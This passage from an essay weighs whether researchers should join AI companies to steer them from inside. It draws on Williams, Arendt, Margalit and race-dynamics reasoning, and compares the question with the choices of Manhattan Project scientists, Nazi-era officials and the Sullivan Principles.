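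Williams grants that Jim would bear some responsibility if he refused, because the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have *made* them happen. Pedro would have killed the people to carry out his own side's plans, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

The rest of the objection concerns what Williams calls commitments. People want food, comfort and entertainment, but they may also build their lives around a person, a cause or a hatred of cruelty. Suppose George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment. A utilitarian will count the satisfaction he would get from refusing, add it to everyone else's gains and losses, and tell him that the total favours taking the job because his rival is keen. If the rival were lazy, George could refuse, so what he must do with his working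 life depends on another man's enthusiasm for weapons that George hates.

Williams thinks this reasoning turns George into a "channel" between everybody's projects and the best overall result. George would have to treat his deepest convictions as one set of preferences among many, and drop them whenever other people's plans meant that acting against them would produce a better total result. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates him from the convictions that his actions come from.

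George's guilt about taking the job would matter to him because it expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. Some utilitarians might want to count that guilt as a reason for him to refuse, but Williams does not rest his objection on it. If taking the job really is best, then the guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing.

Williams leaves mostly open why the same reasoning doesn't excuse Jim from shooting, but he suggests asking how much of an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. If much of it is, shooting one prisoner to save 19 goes against Jim's convictions less than it first seems to. The people in danger are also standing in front of Jim, while George's possible victims are hypothetical. An AI researcher's position resembles both men's. The deaths she fears may never happen, as in George's case, but they would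 include her own and everyone else's.

The integrity objection is a good answer to the claim that a researcher *must* join, which Frowe's account of rescue seemed to imply. A researcher who believes that building these systems is wrong doesn't have to give up that belief because a more reckless applicant exists. But the objection is a poor argument that everybody should refuse. Carlsmith had been working on the risks of AI before he went to Anthropic, and someone committed mainly to preventing a catastrophe may be acting on that commitment by taking the job. The objection has more force against a founder who would rather nobody built advanced AI and builds it only because his rivals will. He has let their plans decide his own, though that can sometimes be right, as it probably is for Jim.

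### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Smart, arguing the opposite side in the same book, thinks that people who follow rules of duty regardless of the results must answer a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to care more about keeping a rule than about preventing avoidable misery. A sharper version of the charge applies to George, who keeps his hands clean while a keener man develops the weapons faster and other people suffer for it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described this as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue.

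Williams answered the charge of self-indulgence in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He argues that the charge accuses someone of having a particular motive, so it isn't enough to show that he passed up the best result. A man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may have been foolish, but hardly anybody would call him self-indulgent, partly because he bore the harm himself. Williams compares someone who acts out of love for Isolde with someone who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, a generous person is self-indulgent if he thinks about his own generosity instead of what somebody needs.

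People who calculate the results can also be self-indulgent in this way. Williams imagines a man who abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A researcher might similarly join an AI company because she enjoys being the responsible person among reckless ones, or is proud of being brave enough to get her hands dirty.

Refusers often say that even if others are going to do evil, it will not come about through them. Williams thinks we can't tell a refuser's motive from these words. The refuser may fear contamination or be too proud to let anyone push him into things, but he may also just hate what he has been asked to do. Even he may find it hard to know which it is. So self-indulgence is not a general objection to refusing, though some refusers and some joiners will be self-indulgent.

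A simpler objection remains, that a refusal may harm other people however pure its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Max Weber's requirement that a responsible politician "give an account of the foreseeable results" of his actions. Jim would have a great deal to account for if he refused. Williams can accept this, since he thinks Jim should probably shoot.

But both of Williams's cases involve what he calls a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to something worse. He adds that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good result has to be. He calls it a "cop-out" to escape every hard case by saying that the results are uncertain, but in AI the uncertainty is real. Carlsmith and Zarkesh both worked at Anthropic and disagree about whether the world is better off because the company exists. Weber's requirement to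 answer for foreseeable results also applies to joining, and those results include helping a company move faster. A researcher who weighs all of this honestly could still decline.

Consequences do give us a reason to criticize someone who refuses to join and then does nothing else. Even an absolutist can care about consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because absolute prohibitions are only part of his ethics. A researcher may think she must never build a dangerous system and also ought to help prevent the harm it could do, by studying it from outside or campaigning for laws against it.

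Williams makes another point in George's favour. If it is good that some people have strong moral dispositions, we can't also expect them to set those dispositions aside whenever a calculation goes the other way. They will sometimes do what a utilitarian considers wrong, and it may still be good that they are like that. This is particularly relevant to weapons laboratories, because there is nearly always a keener candidate. If mentioning him were enough to overcome a chemist's scruples, scruples would hardly ever keep anybody out of such work.

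### Forgetting that it was an evil

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), written after she had reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, Hannah Arendt describes a defence she heard in many variations after the war. People who had served the Nazi state, which was much worse than an AI company, said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things from happening, and that those who withdrew had thought only of saving their own precious souls.

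Arendt replies that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thinks that the Nazi government deliberately used the acceptance of lesser evils to accustom officials and the public to evil itself. A gradual series of anti-Jewish measures preceded the extermination of the Jews. At each one, people argued that going along with it was the only way to avoid something worse, until nothing worse was possible.

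The same process could work on a much smaller scale without anybody planning it, because people judge a lesser evil by comparing it with the alternative, and the alternative can change. A careful AI company might test each new model for 12 weeks while its rivals test for eight. If the rivals cut their testing to four weeks, the company might cut its own to six, and if they then cut to one, it might cut to two. At every stage its staff could truthfully say that it is the most careful company and that the industry would be worse without it, even though it would end up testing for far less time than its rivals did at the start.

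One reply is that Arendt was writing about an extreme case. She says that most of her argument applies to totalitarian governments, under which nobody could take part in public life without becoming implicated in the regime's crimes. An employee of an AI company can criticise it and resign, and dropping a promise about safety is not a step towards genocide. Nor does everyone who chooses the lesser evil forget that it is an evil. Carlsmith published his doubts about his employer when he took the job, so anybody can check later whether he has lost sight of them. This reply defeats the claim that nobody may ever choose the lesser evil, which Arendt's history doesn't prove. But it doesn't answer her warning about gradual steps, which is a reason for people to write down beforehand what they would refuse to accept, in absolute terms rather than by comparison with rivals.

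Arendt concedes to people who want to steer from inside that staying in might have made political sense if insiders had overthrown Hitler, or even tried to, in the early years, because only insiders can bring down a totalitarian government short of defeat in war. But the people who defended staying in were not, as a rule, conspirators. Most were civil servants whose expertise the regime couldn't have done without. By her test, someone who says he stayed in order to steer should be able to name something he tried to change.

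Arendt also has a good answer to the replaceability argument. Eichmann and others said they were only cogs, and that somebody else would have done the work if they hadn't. She accepts that this may accurately describe a bureaucracy, which has to be able to replace anyone. But a court tries a person, and it will then ask why he became a cog or remained one. He doesn't answer that by saying somebody else would have taken the job. Williams would probably agree, since the laboratory will be fully staffed even if George refuses and his rival takes the job, but that doesn't give George a reason to want to work there.

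Arendt thinks that the few who refused to take part did so because they could not have lived with themselves as murderers. That sounds like the possessive attitude that Glover described. She answers that people can take responsibility for the world only if they have some political power, and that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse for doing no more than staying out. Many Germans could plead this, but leading AI researchers usually can't. Companies compete to hire them and politicians may listen to them, so even if they have good reason to stay out, they have much less reason to stay silent.

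Arendt also thinks refusal can be effective, because adults who say that they "obey" are in fact giving their support, and no leader can achieve anything without it. How effective it is depends on how many people refuse. If George is the only chemist with scruples, his refusal hands the job to a keener man. If a third of chemists refuse, the laboratory may still fill its posts, with nobody left inside to object. If nearly all of them refuse, it may have to close. Refusal by some chemists could therefore do harm even though refusal by nearly all would do good. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who refuses in order to change things, but not for someone who refuses because she thinks the work is wrong.

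### Compromises to avoid come what may

Some people accept that a good cause may require ugly bargains but think a few bargains can never be justified. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls these rotten compromises. In a talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), he defines one as an agreement that sets up or helps maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that combines cruelty with humiliation. He forbids such agreements "come what may" because he thinks morality rests on treating people as human, so a regime like this attacks morality as a whole.

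Margalit's main example is the Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in return for a promise to make no more territorial demands. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), he argues that the agreement was rotten because it was made with Hitler. It would not have been rotten if a decent German government had asked for the same land on behalf of the Germans who lived there. Nobody, including Churchill, doubted that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, sincerely wanted peace, but Margalit considers his failure to recognise radical evil a moral failure. By the same reasoning, the sincerity that AI founders often appeal to excuses little.

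Margalit objects to the content of the United States Constitution. The framers secured the union by accepting slavery, and they required free states to return people who had escaped from it. He judges this to be a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment, which spoils something without destroying it. Starr explains in *Cockroaches and Compromise* that, on Margalit's view, one rotten part makes the whole agreement unjustified, however good the rest is.

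Margalit thinks only a tiny minority of compromises are rotten, and he would tolerate many shabby ones for the sake of peace. Taking a job at an AI company is not usually a rotten compromise, even if the company's work endangers everyone, because exposing people to a risk is different from subjecting them to cruelty and humiliation. His idea matters more to people who fear concentration of power. If a developer agreed to help a dictatorship track and imprison a persecuted minority, then on Margalit's view the deal would be unjustified even if the money kept the developer at the frontier and paid for excellent safety research.

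A threshold deontologist would object that "come what may" is too strong if the alternative is human extinction. Margalit himself hesitated when an audience member asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons. He answered that one shouldn't make a deal with such a regime unless it is coercing people, in which case he has no recipe. His prohibition may also depend on matters of degree. According to a review in Commonweal, he treats compromise with Stalin as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler because he thinks Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not reject the idea of a shared humanity. Such distinctions make the rule start to look like another way of weighing evils.

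So the objection succeeds against a rule with no exceptions, but it gives little help to an AI company in the imaginary developer's position. Margalit thinks coercion requires a threat, and a competitor who is simply building a better model hasn't threatened anyone.

### A race that its runners create

The remaining objection concerns what happens when many people accept the argument for joining. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine a company called OpenMind, which emulates a human brain on a computer. The emulation, Emma, is probably conscious. OpenMind confines her, deceives her and alters her values to make her safe and useful. The company could argue that treating her well would take time, letting less ethical companies reach the market first and treat emulations far worse.

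Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that act on it create the competition they fear. If they all ignored it, the excuse would disappear. Bradley and Saad allow that this may not settle the matter. Their case also differs from the ordinary AI race, since Emma suffers for the benefit of others, while a careful developer claims to protect the same people it endangers.

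Some invented figures show how the trap works. Two AI developers each believe that they are the more careful one, and each estimates the chance of catastrophe like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 2% | 25% |
| **We race** | 10% | 20% |

A developer should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because a 2 per cent risk is better than 10, and race if it expects its rival to race, because 20 per cent is better than 25. Both developers can therefore race in good conscience, each correctly by its own estimates, and face ten times the danger they would have faced if they had trusted each other. On these figures, a developer should race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 62 per cent likely to race. A developer that announces that the race is inevitable also gives its rival a reason to think so.

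Smart replied to arguments of this form, though he was writing about moral rules, not races. He pointed out that people who ask "what if everybody did that?" tend to assume that either everybody will or nobody will, when in fact some will and some won't. A researcher deciding whether to accept a job is not deciding for the whole industry. This is a good defence for most employees, since one more hire at Anthropic hardly changes what OpenAI expects Google to do.

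The defence that someone else would do the work anyway is weak for founders and chief executives, because their rivals watch them closely. Williams notes that an example's influence depends on how public the act is and who does it, and he thinks George's decision is too obscure to influence anyone. But a famous scientist who starts a laboratory because others are bound to build AI anyway sets an example that others with money and talent can follow.

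Carlsmith's reply is better. He argues that some developers will race whatever anyone else does. In the table, the rival is then certain to race, so holding back alone only makes things worse. But this reply depends on evidence about particular competitors, which can change. Margalit suggests judging a society by its live options, the courses of action that a significant number of people in or near it already support. He holds Thomas Jefferson responsible for accepting slavery because abolition was a live option at the time. By September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, so slowing down together had become a live option too.

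Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. Unlike a company that is behind, the leader can't say that it is trying to catch up with someone more reckless. In September 2026 Karpf described Anthropic as the company winning the race, which would have put this burden on Anthropic. Amodei's call for everyone to slow down was one way of trying to meet it. OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have the same burden whenever either was ahead.

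## What happened to people who joined earlier projects to steer them?

Physicists, diplomats, doctors and a clergyman on the board of General Motors all used versions of the argument for joining decades before anyone applied it to AI companies. Their cases differ greatly in gravity. Some of them served a government that murdered millions of people, and no AI company has done anything comparable. The comparison covers only their reasoning, and it is useful because we know what happened next. For each person, it helps to ask what he feared, how much power he had to change the project, whether he had decided what would make him leave, and what happened as a result.

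### Rotblat and the German bomb

Early in 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States was designing the atomic bomb. According to a description of an interview with him in the online archive Digital Commonwealth, he thought the Allies needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

Joseph Rotblat recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) that he doubted Hitler would ever have an atomic bomb as soon as he arrived, because the Americans were making an enormous effort with their resources intact and were still a long way from finishing. He unhappily carried on, he explains, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

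That March, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves sometimes dined with the family Rotblat was staying with. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes feeling that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. According to The New York Review of Books, the remark shocked him but did not finally make him leave. He asked to go late in 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

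Rotblat does not mention setting a condition for leaving when he joined. He hardly needed one, because his reason for joining depended on a belief about Germany that he could discover to be false. A person who joins to be a good influence has no such test, since she can always hope that her influence will do good later. Even with a reason he could test, Rotblat stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt it, waiting for something close to proof.

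Rotblat had almost no power over the project. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it. The intelligence chief admitted the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. People who resign from AI companies can often publish their reasons, but Rotblat's colleagues did not know his resignation was a protest, so it could not persuade anybody at Los Alamos.

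Most scientists on the Manhattan Project stayed. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only one to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. Rotblat pieced together why others had stayed from conversations before and long after he left. Scientists most often told him they were curious whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists there had no scruples.

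That last judgement is only one man's impression, and wanting to end the war with Japan was a serious moral reason. But many scientists had joined because of Germany, and when that reason lapsed, a different one replaced it. Nobody asked them to consider whether they would have joined for the new reason.

Rotblat's influence came after he left. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

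### Szilard and the scientists in Chicago

At the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, some scientists stayed and tried to change how the government would use the bomb. Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, had done as much as anyone to start the project. He developed the idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter signed by Albert Einstein that urged the United States to begin work. He wanted the United States to get the bomb before Germany did. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was more afraid of what the United States would do.

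In June 1945 he and six colleagues, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explained that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. They argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, and proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if no agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should want to delay the start of an arms race, because its own stockpile would grow in the meantime. They expected the race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four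 years after Hiroshima.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and Stimson may never have seen it. Stimson's advisers on the bomb, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using it without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by a "soundproof wall".

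Four scientists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had better access because they advised the Interim Committee directly. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wanted to save American lives, and believed that using the bomb might also help prevent future wars. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised, a disclaimer that is less convincing because they had just given their opinion on one of those problems. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific information.

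Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. He first wanted to ask the United States to avoid using the bomb at all costs, but he softened the wording to attract support. In a covering letter for an early version, he reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that the scientists would have less excuse for silence (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*). The final version is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test. In it, Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them (Szilard 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*).

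*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes how little the petition achieved. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, and Teller later said he was ashamed to have given in. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, many people signed it before the military stopped it as a security risk. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, and when it reached him he kept it until August. Stimson was away, so his assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Few of the signers continued in weapons work, either because they could not get security clearance or because they still objected to the work.

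The petition might not have changed Truman's mind even if he had read it. But the scientists had asked at a bad time. In 1942 the army could not have built a bomb without them, and they could have asked then for a say in how it would be used. By July 1945 the bomb worked, and the army needed their consent much less. Szilard had also, in effect, joined without setting conditions for staying or leaving, so when Germany fell, all he could do was write letters.

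### Bethe's attempt to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible

Scientists had a chance to object earlier to the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion, whose size has no built-in limit. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

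Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met in October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman, to consider the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none would endorse giving it high priority (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, arguing that it might become a weapon of genocide and that existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet one. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Developers who debate whether to pause alone or only if their rivals do are having a similar disagreement.

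Truman overruled them in January 1950 and announced that the programme would go ahead. He also directed the committee not to discuss its reasons. The advisers could therefore influence the decision only if Truman chose to listen, and they couldn't appeal to the public when he didn't.

It is hard to say what would have happened if Truman had listened. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, write that the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later showed that the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement. If so, the premise that others would build the hydrogen bomb anyway was true, at least for the Soviet Union. But the committee could not have known this in 1949, and Truman could have made the offer while theoretical work continued and would have lost little by doing so.

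Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, and he publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb. Garwin and Gottfried quote a 1950 article in which he argued that a war fought with such weapons would destroy the liberties and human values that Americans meant to defend. Yet that summer he began working on the bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said he had mainly hoped to prove it impossible. Such a proof would have protected both countries, since the Soviet Union could not have built the bomb either.

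This was a better plan for steering from inside than most, because it depended on his particular skill, needed no one's permission, and he would know if it had failed. For some months it seemed to be working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found mistakes in the 1946 calculations by Teller's group, and found that the design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi then found more difficulties. But in the spring of 1951, Teller and Ulam thought of a different design that was very likely to work.

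Bethe's stated reason for joining was gone, as Rotblat's was when Germany abandoned its bomb, but Bethe stayed. He told the 1954 hearing that once the weapon was possible, he felt the United States should have it first and as soon as possible. He headed a theoretical group at Los Alamos and spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953. The laboratory successfully tested the new design on 1 November 1952.

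Garwin and von Hippel (2005), in *In Memoriam*, quote another explanation Bethe gave: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". He also thought he might be a force for disarmament if he was around Los Alamos. He said this had seemed quite logical, but he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

Teller's departure complicates that explanation. In Williams's story about George, a reluctant chemist might slow the work by taking a job that would otherwise go to a keener man. At Los Alamos, Teller was the keener man. Colleagues urged him to direct the theoretical design of the test device, but he disliked the schedule and the people he would have to work with, and he resigned in 1951. Bethe, who was reluctant about the weapon, then helped the laboratory finish on time. He credited the whole group, which may well have managed without him too, but his reluctance didn't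 make him any less useful in building the weapon.

The General Advisory Committee, which had opposed the crash programme as Bethe had, also dropped its opposition. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes Oppenheimer's testimony that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". According to testimony at the hearing, the committee would never have opposed the weapon in 1949 if this programme had been proposed then. That is odd, because the majority had objected mainly to the danger to mankind, which was greater if the design worked. By 1951 the United States had publicly committed itself and could no longer realistically renounce the weapon as an example to others, but technical success still seems to have weakened a moral objection.

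In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay written in 1954 and kept secret for more than 25 years, Bethe (1982) called the weapon "a calamity". He still believed that the government should have explored an agreement with Russia. He also defended his own work, writing that anyone in a race must clearly try to win it, "but one can try to forestall the race itself". In 1983 he was harsher, saying that the weapon was unnecessary and should not have been built, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*.

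He did become an influential advocate of disarmament. He chaired a government panel on banning nuclear tests, which helped lead to a partial ban in 1963, and he co-wrote an influential article against missile defence before the 1972 treaty that limited it. It is unclear how much of this influence came from his work on the hydrogen bomb, since he was already among the most respected physicists in the country and his article on missile defence appeared in a public magazine. In 1995, aged 88, he called on all scientists to stop developing nuclear weapons. He argued that individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills", although in 1950 he had thought that someone else would supply those skills if he didn't.

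### Officials who said they stayed to prevent worse

Arendt heard many former servants of the Nazi state say they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse things, and some made this argument in court. Ernst von Weizsäcker was state secretary at the German Foreign Office, the most senior post under the minister, from 1938 to 1943. His lawyers argued that he had opposed Hitler's wars and kept his post to work for peace and help the resistance. In April 1949 an American tribunal in Nuremberg convicted him for his part in the aggression against Czechoslovakia and in the deportation of Jews, and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

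In *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), Military Tribunal IV said that a man may not consent to murder in the hope of later ridding society of the chief murderer, because the murder is happening now and the later good is only a hope. When the tribunal reviewed the convictions that December, it repeated that inner disapproval is no defence for someone who took a consenting part in a crime, and then looked at what Weizsaecker had done.

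Two of the three judges decided that the conviction over Czechoslovakia was a mistake. Von Weizsäcker knew of Hitler's plan and told foreign diplomats things he knew were false, but he had not planned the invasion or deceived the Czechs, the British or the French about the danger. The tribunal cut his sentence to five years. It still thought that his efforts to warn the Western powers had been "half-hearted". He had tried harder in other crises, when he feared that Hitler would bring Britain and France into a war against Germany. He seems to have been steering towards what was good for Germany, which did little for the Czechs when their interests conflicted with Germany's.

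Von Weizsäcker's conviction for the deportations stood. Other officials had asked the Foreign Office whether it objected to deporting Jews from France, and he and a colleague replied that it did not, though they knew the plan violated international law. The defence argued that the decision had already been made, so the Foreign Office's answer didn't matter. The tribunal accepted that Hitler and the police had planned the deportations. But it held that the Foreign Office was responsible for advising the government on international law, and that he had a duty to give truthful advice even if he couldn't make anyone follow it. One judge disagreed and thought the reply meant only that there were no foreign-policy grounds for objecting.

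Von Weizsäcker had very little power to stop the deportations, but he could object to them, and objecting was a large part of his job. If he would not object, he could hardly justify keeping the post by saying that he might use it later for something better.

He also had trouble proving that he had resisted. He did not mention resistance when he testified in an earlier Nuremberg trial or when he vouched for former subordinates, and explained that he was "not a man to boast about himself". Much of the evidence was vague about dates and people. A genuine resister has to hide what he is doing, so his silence doesn't show that he was lying, but a sincere insider can therefore leave almost the same record as a careerist.

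Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the Justice Ministry in 1941 and 1942, told the judges at his trial that if he had resigned, a worse man would have taken his place. He was probably right, since brutality increased after he left, according to Famous Trials, a website on historic court cases. He also claimed credit for resisting a proposal to send "half Jews" to concentration camps, but his alternative was to let them choose between sterilisation and deportation.

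The tribunal that tried him conceded that there was much truth in his prediction and believed that he had loathed the evil he did, but it still sentenced him to life imprisonment. To keep the ministry in Hitler's favour and out of the hands of the police, he had made the courts do work that the police would otherwise have done. His prediction was correct, but people died because of what he did to keep his post.

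### The hospital doctors

German courts were more sympathetic to some doctors who took part in the killing of psychiatric patients. From 1939, officials in Berlin used forms filled in by hospitals to choose victims, then sent the hospitals lists of patients to be transported to killing centres. Some hospital doctors later said that they had hated the programme and stayed so that they could strike names off the lists. They said that if they had refused, the government would have replaced them with loyal Nazis who would have let everyone on the lists be taken.

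The doctors' situation was close to Jim's, except that they faced it repeatedly and as part of their job. Unlike von Weizsäcker, some of them could point to patients who had survived. After the war, several trial courts acquitted doctors who said they had taken part to save patients. In 1949 the Supreme Court for the British Zone, which reviewed such cases from north-western Germany, ruled that the doctors had not acted lawfully, because nobody may weigh innocent lives against each other by number. But it was willing to exempt a doctor from punishment if he had truly taken part only to save as many people as he could.

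Legal scholars argued over the ruling. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railwayman who diverts a runaway goods train away from a crowded passenger train and onto a track where it will kill a few workers. Welzel thought the law should not blame the railwayman. This early version of the trolley problem came out of a real dispute about people who had said they were choosing the lesser evil.

The goods train will run whether or not the railwayman helps, but the killing programme depended on hospitals to fill in forms and hand over patients. Each doctor who cooperated to save some of his patients also helped the programme run smoothly. The court's exemption depended on the doctor's real motive as well, and much of the evidence about that came from the doctor himself.

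Protesting publicly from outside was a cleaner course, though a dangerous one. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from his pulpit, and copies of the sermon spread across Germany. Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients later that month. Other pressures probably contributed, and staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs until the end of the war. But Galen's protest seems to have helped stop the gassing, which the doctors could not do by quietly deleting names. His position also helped, because the regime could replace a doctor more easily than it could arrest a bishop.

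### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, became the first Black director of General Motors in 1971. That year he urged the company to leave South Africa, where apartheid laws denied the Black majority the vote and segregated nearly every part of life. The other shareholders overwhelmingly voted against him. He then tried to change how the American companies that stayed there operated.

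In 1977 he published a code that became known as the Sullivan Principles. Companies that signed it promised to end segregation in their workplaces, pay people equally for equal work, train and promote Black employees, and improve their lives outside work through housing, schools and health care. Twelve companies signed at first, and eventually well over 100 did. A consulting firm graded them each year, and universities and pension funds used the grades to decide which companies' shares to hold. Sullivan had no authority over the companies, but a bad grade could lose them investors, which gave him power that Szilard and Bethe had lacked.

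Critics, including the South African bishop Desmond Tutu, thought the code made apartheid more comfortable when the point was to abolish it. A company could treat its own staff well, pay taxes to the government and cite its signing of the code as a reason to stay in the country. American companies also employed only a tiny fraction of the country's Black workers. Sullivan partly accepted the criticism, and in 1984 he extended the code to require companies to oppose the apartheid laws.

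In 1985 he went further and said he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if the government did not abolish apartheid within two years. The government repealed some of its laws in that time, including the pass laws that controlled where Black people could travel and live, and a company that wanted to stay could have called this progress. But the central laws remained, and Black South Africans still could not vote for the national parliament. In June 1987 Sullivan called on every American company to leave within nine months and urged the United States to stop trading with the country.

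Many companies had already decided to leave. General Motors and IBM had announced their departures in October 1986, when South Africa was in economic and political crisis and protests in the United States were making it expensive to stay. Some companies sold their businesses to local managers who carried on much as before, and others stayed and continued the programme without Sullivan. South Africa repealed the remaining apartheid laws in 1991 and held its first election open to all races in 1994. Sanctions, internal unrest, the end of the Cold War and years of negotiation all played a part, so nobody can say how much the principles or the deadline contributed.

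### Leverage, drift and exit

| Who | What he feared | Power to change the project | Condition for leaving | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | A German atomic bomb | Almost none | Unstated, but his reason could lapse | He left, and the project continued |
| Szilard | A German bomb, then an arms race | Considerable early, slight by 1945 | None | The government ignored his petition |
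| Bethe | The hydrogen bomb, then a Soviet lead | Great technical skill, no say in policy | None | He helped to build it, then worked for arms control |
| Von Weizsäcker | A war that Germany would lose | He could formally object | None | He raised no objection to deportations and went to prison |
| Hospital doctors | A replacement who would save nobody | They could remove some names | Usually none | Some patients lived, others died, and courts spared some doctors |
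| Sullivan | US companies propping up apartheid | Public grades that investors used | Apartheid abolished by 1987 | He called for withdrawal, and many companies left |

These cases can show how steering from inside goes wrong, but not how often it does. We know about these men because they won prizes, wrote memoirs, stood trial or became famous campaigners. An official who quietly talked his minister out of a terrible plan may have left no trace, and the same may be true of the many people who joined to change something and then forgot that aim.

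The men with the most leverage had either something the project still needed or an audience outside it. Being close to power was not enough. Oppenheimer's committee advised the government at the highest level and was overruled, while Sullivan could reach the companies through their investors. Leverage that comes from being needed can disappear quickly once the work is done, as Szilard found. A researcher who wants a say in how her company uses a system should therefore ask for it before the system works, and she can rely more on an agreement that outsiders can enforce than on a promise that her managers will listen.

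The scientists' drift from one reason to another was easy to miss because a conscientious person could care about each new reason, whether it was ending the war with Japan or keeping ahead of the Soviet Union. But they adopted these reasons after they had joined, when leaving would have meant giving up their colleagues and an exciting problem. A fair test is whether the new reason alone would have persuaded them to join at the beginning. Bethe's opposition to the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 suggests that keeping ahead of the Soviet Union would not have persuaded him then.

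Rotblat and Sullivan are the only men in the table who left or called for withdrawal when their reason for taking part failed. Rotblat's reason depended on a fact he could check. Sullivan set a deadline and a standard that the companies' small improvements could not meet, and he announced both publicly, so backing down would have embarrassed him. Neither man's condition stopped the project, because an exit condition binds only the person who sets it. Sullivan's had more effect than Rotblat's because other people knew about it in advance and could put pressure on the companies as the deadline approached. Anthropic's original promise to pause was also a public condition, but the company bound by it could also rewrite it.

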